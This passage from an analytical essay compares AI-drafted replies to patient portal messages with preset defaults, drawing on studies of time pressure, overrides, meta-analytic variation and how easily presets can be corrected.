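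Pressure to answer faster might also strengthen a draft's influence, but only if clinicians had very little time. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, ran four experiments in which people decided whether to donate to a charity or service organization. Presetting a donation increased giving when people had to decide quickly, in some cases within two seconds, but made little or no difference when they had longer. This pattern appeared even when participants didn't know their time was limited.

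Clinicians usually spend much longer than two seconds on a message. White and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on choosing light bulbs, in which a preset's effect was no stronger for people who decided in about 20 seconds than for those who took a minute. Physicians in San Diego read each message for about half a minute, so a target that cut a few seconds from that would probably matter little. A target that left time only to glance at each draft and approve it might matter more, though nobody has tested this with clinicians.

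### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is strongest when the reply already contains the draft. The clinician can change the text, just as a prescriber can change the number of tablets, but the Bronx trial shows that a preset can affect decisions even when people are free to change it. The Michigan interviews suggest that clinicians may not know when a preset has influenced them, so a survey asking whether drafts influence their advice would be a poor test.

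In the Synthroid example, physicians overrode the preset when they had a clear medical reason, so clinicians are likely to correct drafts on points they consider important. But in the study by Sharma and colleagues, some ophthalmologists left advice in place because it was not completely wrong, accepting changes they considered unimportant.

One argument against the comparison is that the effect of presets varies too much between decisions for an average to predict the effect of drafted portal replies. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that presetting an option raised its uptake by an average of 27 points in studies with a yes-or-no choice. But 10 of the 58 results they combined showed no significant effect, and in two, presetting the option lowered its uptake. White and colleagues cite a study of human papillomavirus vaccination in which 52% of parents agreed when the vaccine was the preset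 choice, compared with 75% when it was not.

The other main objection is that clinicians can reject a draft before starting from it, whereas the opioid preset was already in every order. This is a good reason to expect drafts to have less effect across an inbox than a typical preset, as long as clinicians can still choose a blank reply. It is a weaker reason to expect less effect in replies that do start from a draft, because clinicians will accept some advice there that they would not have given.

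Presets are also easier to correct than drafts. If a preset of 10 tablets turns out to be too few, a hospital can change it for all prescribers at once. The advice in drafts differs from message to message, so a committee cannot look it up, and correcting one draft does not change the next.
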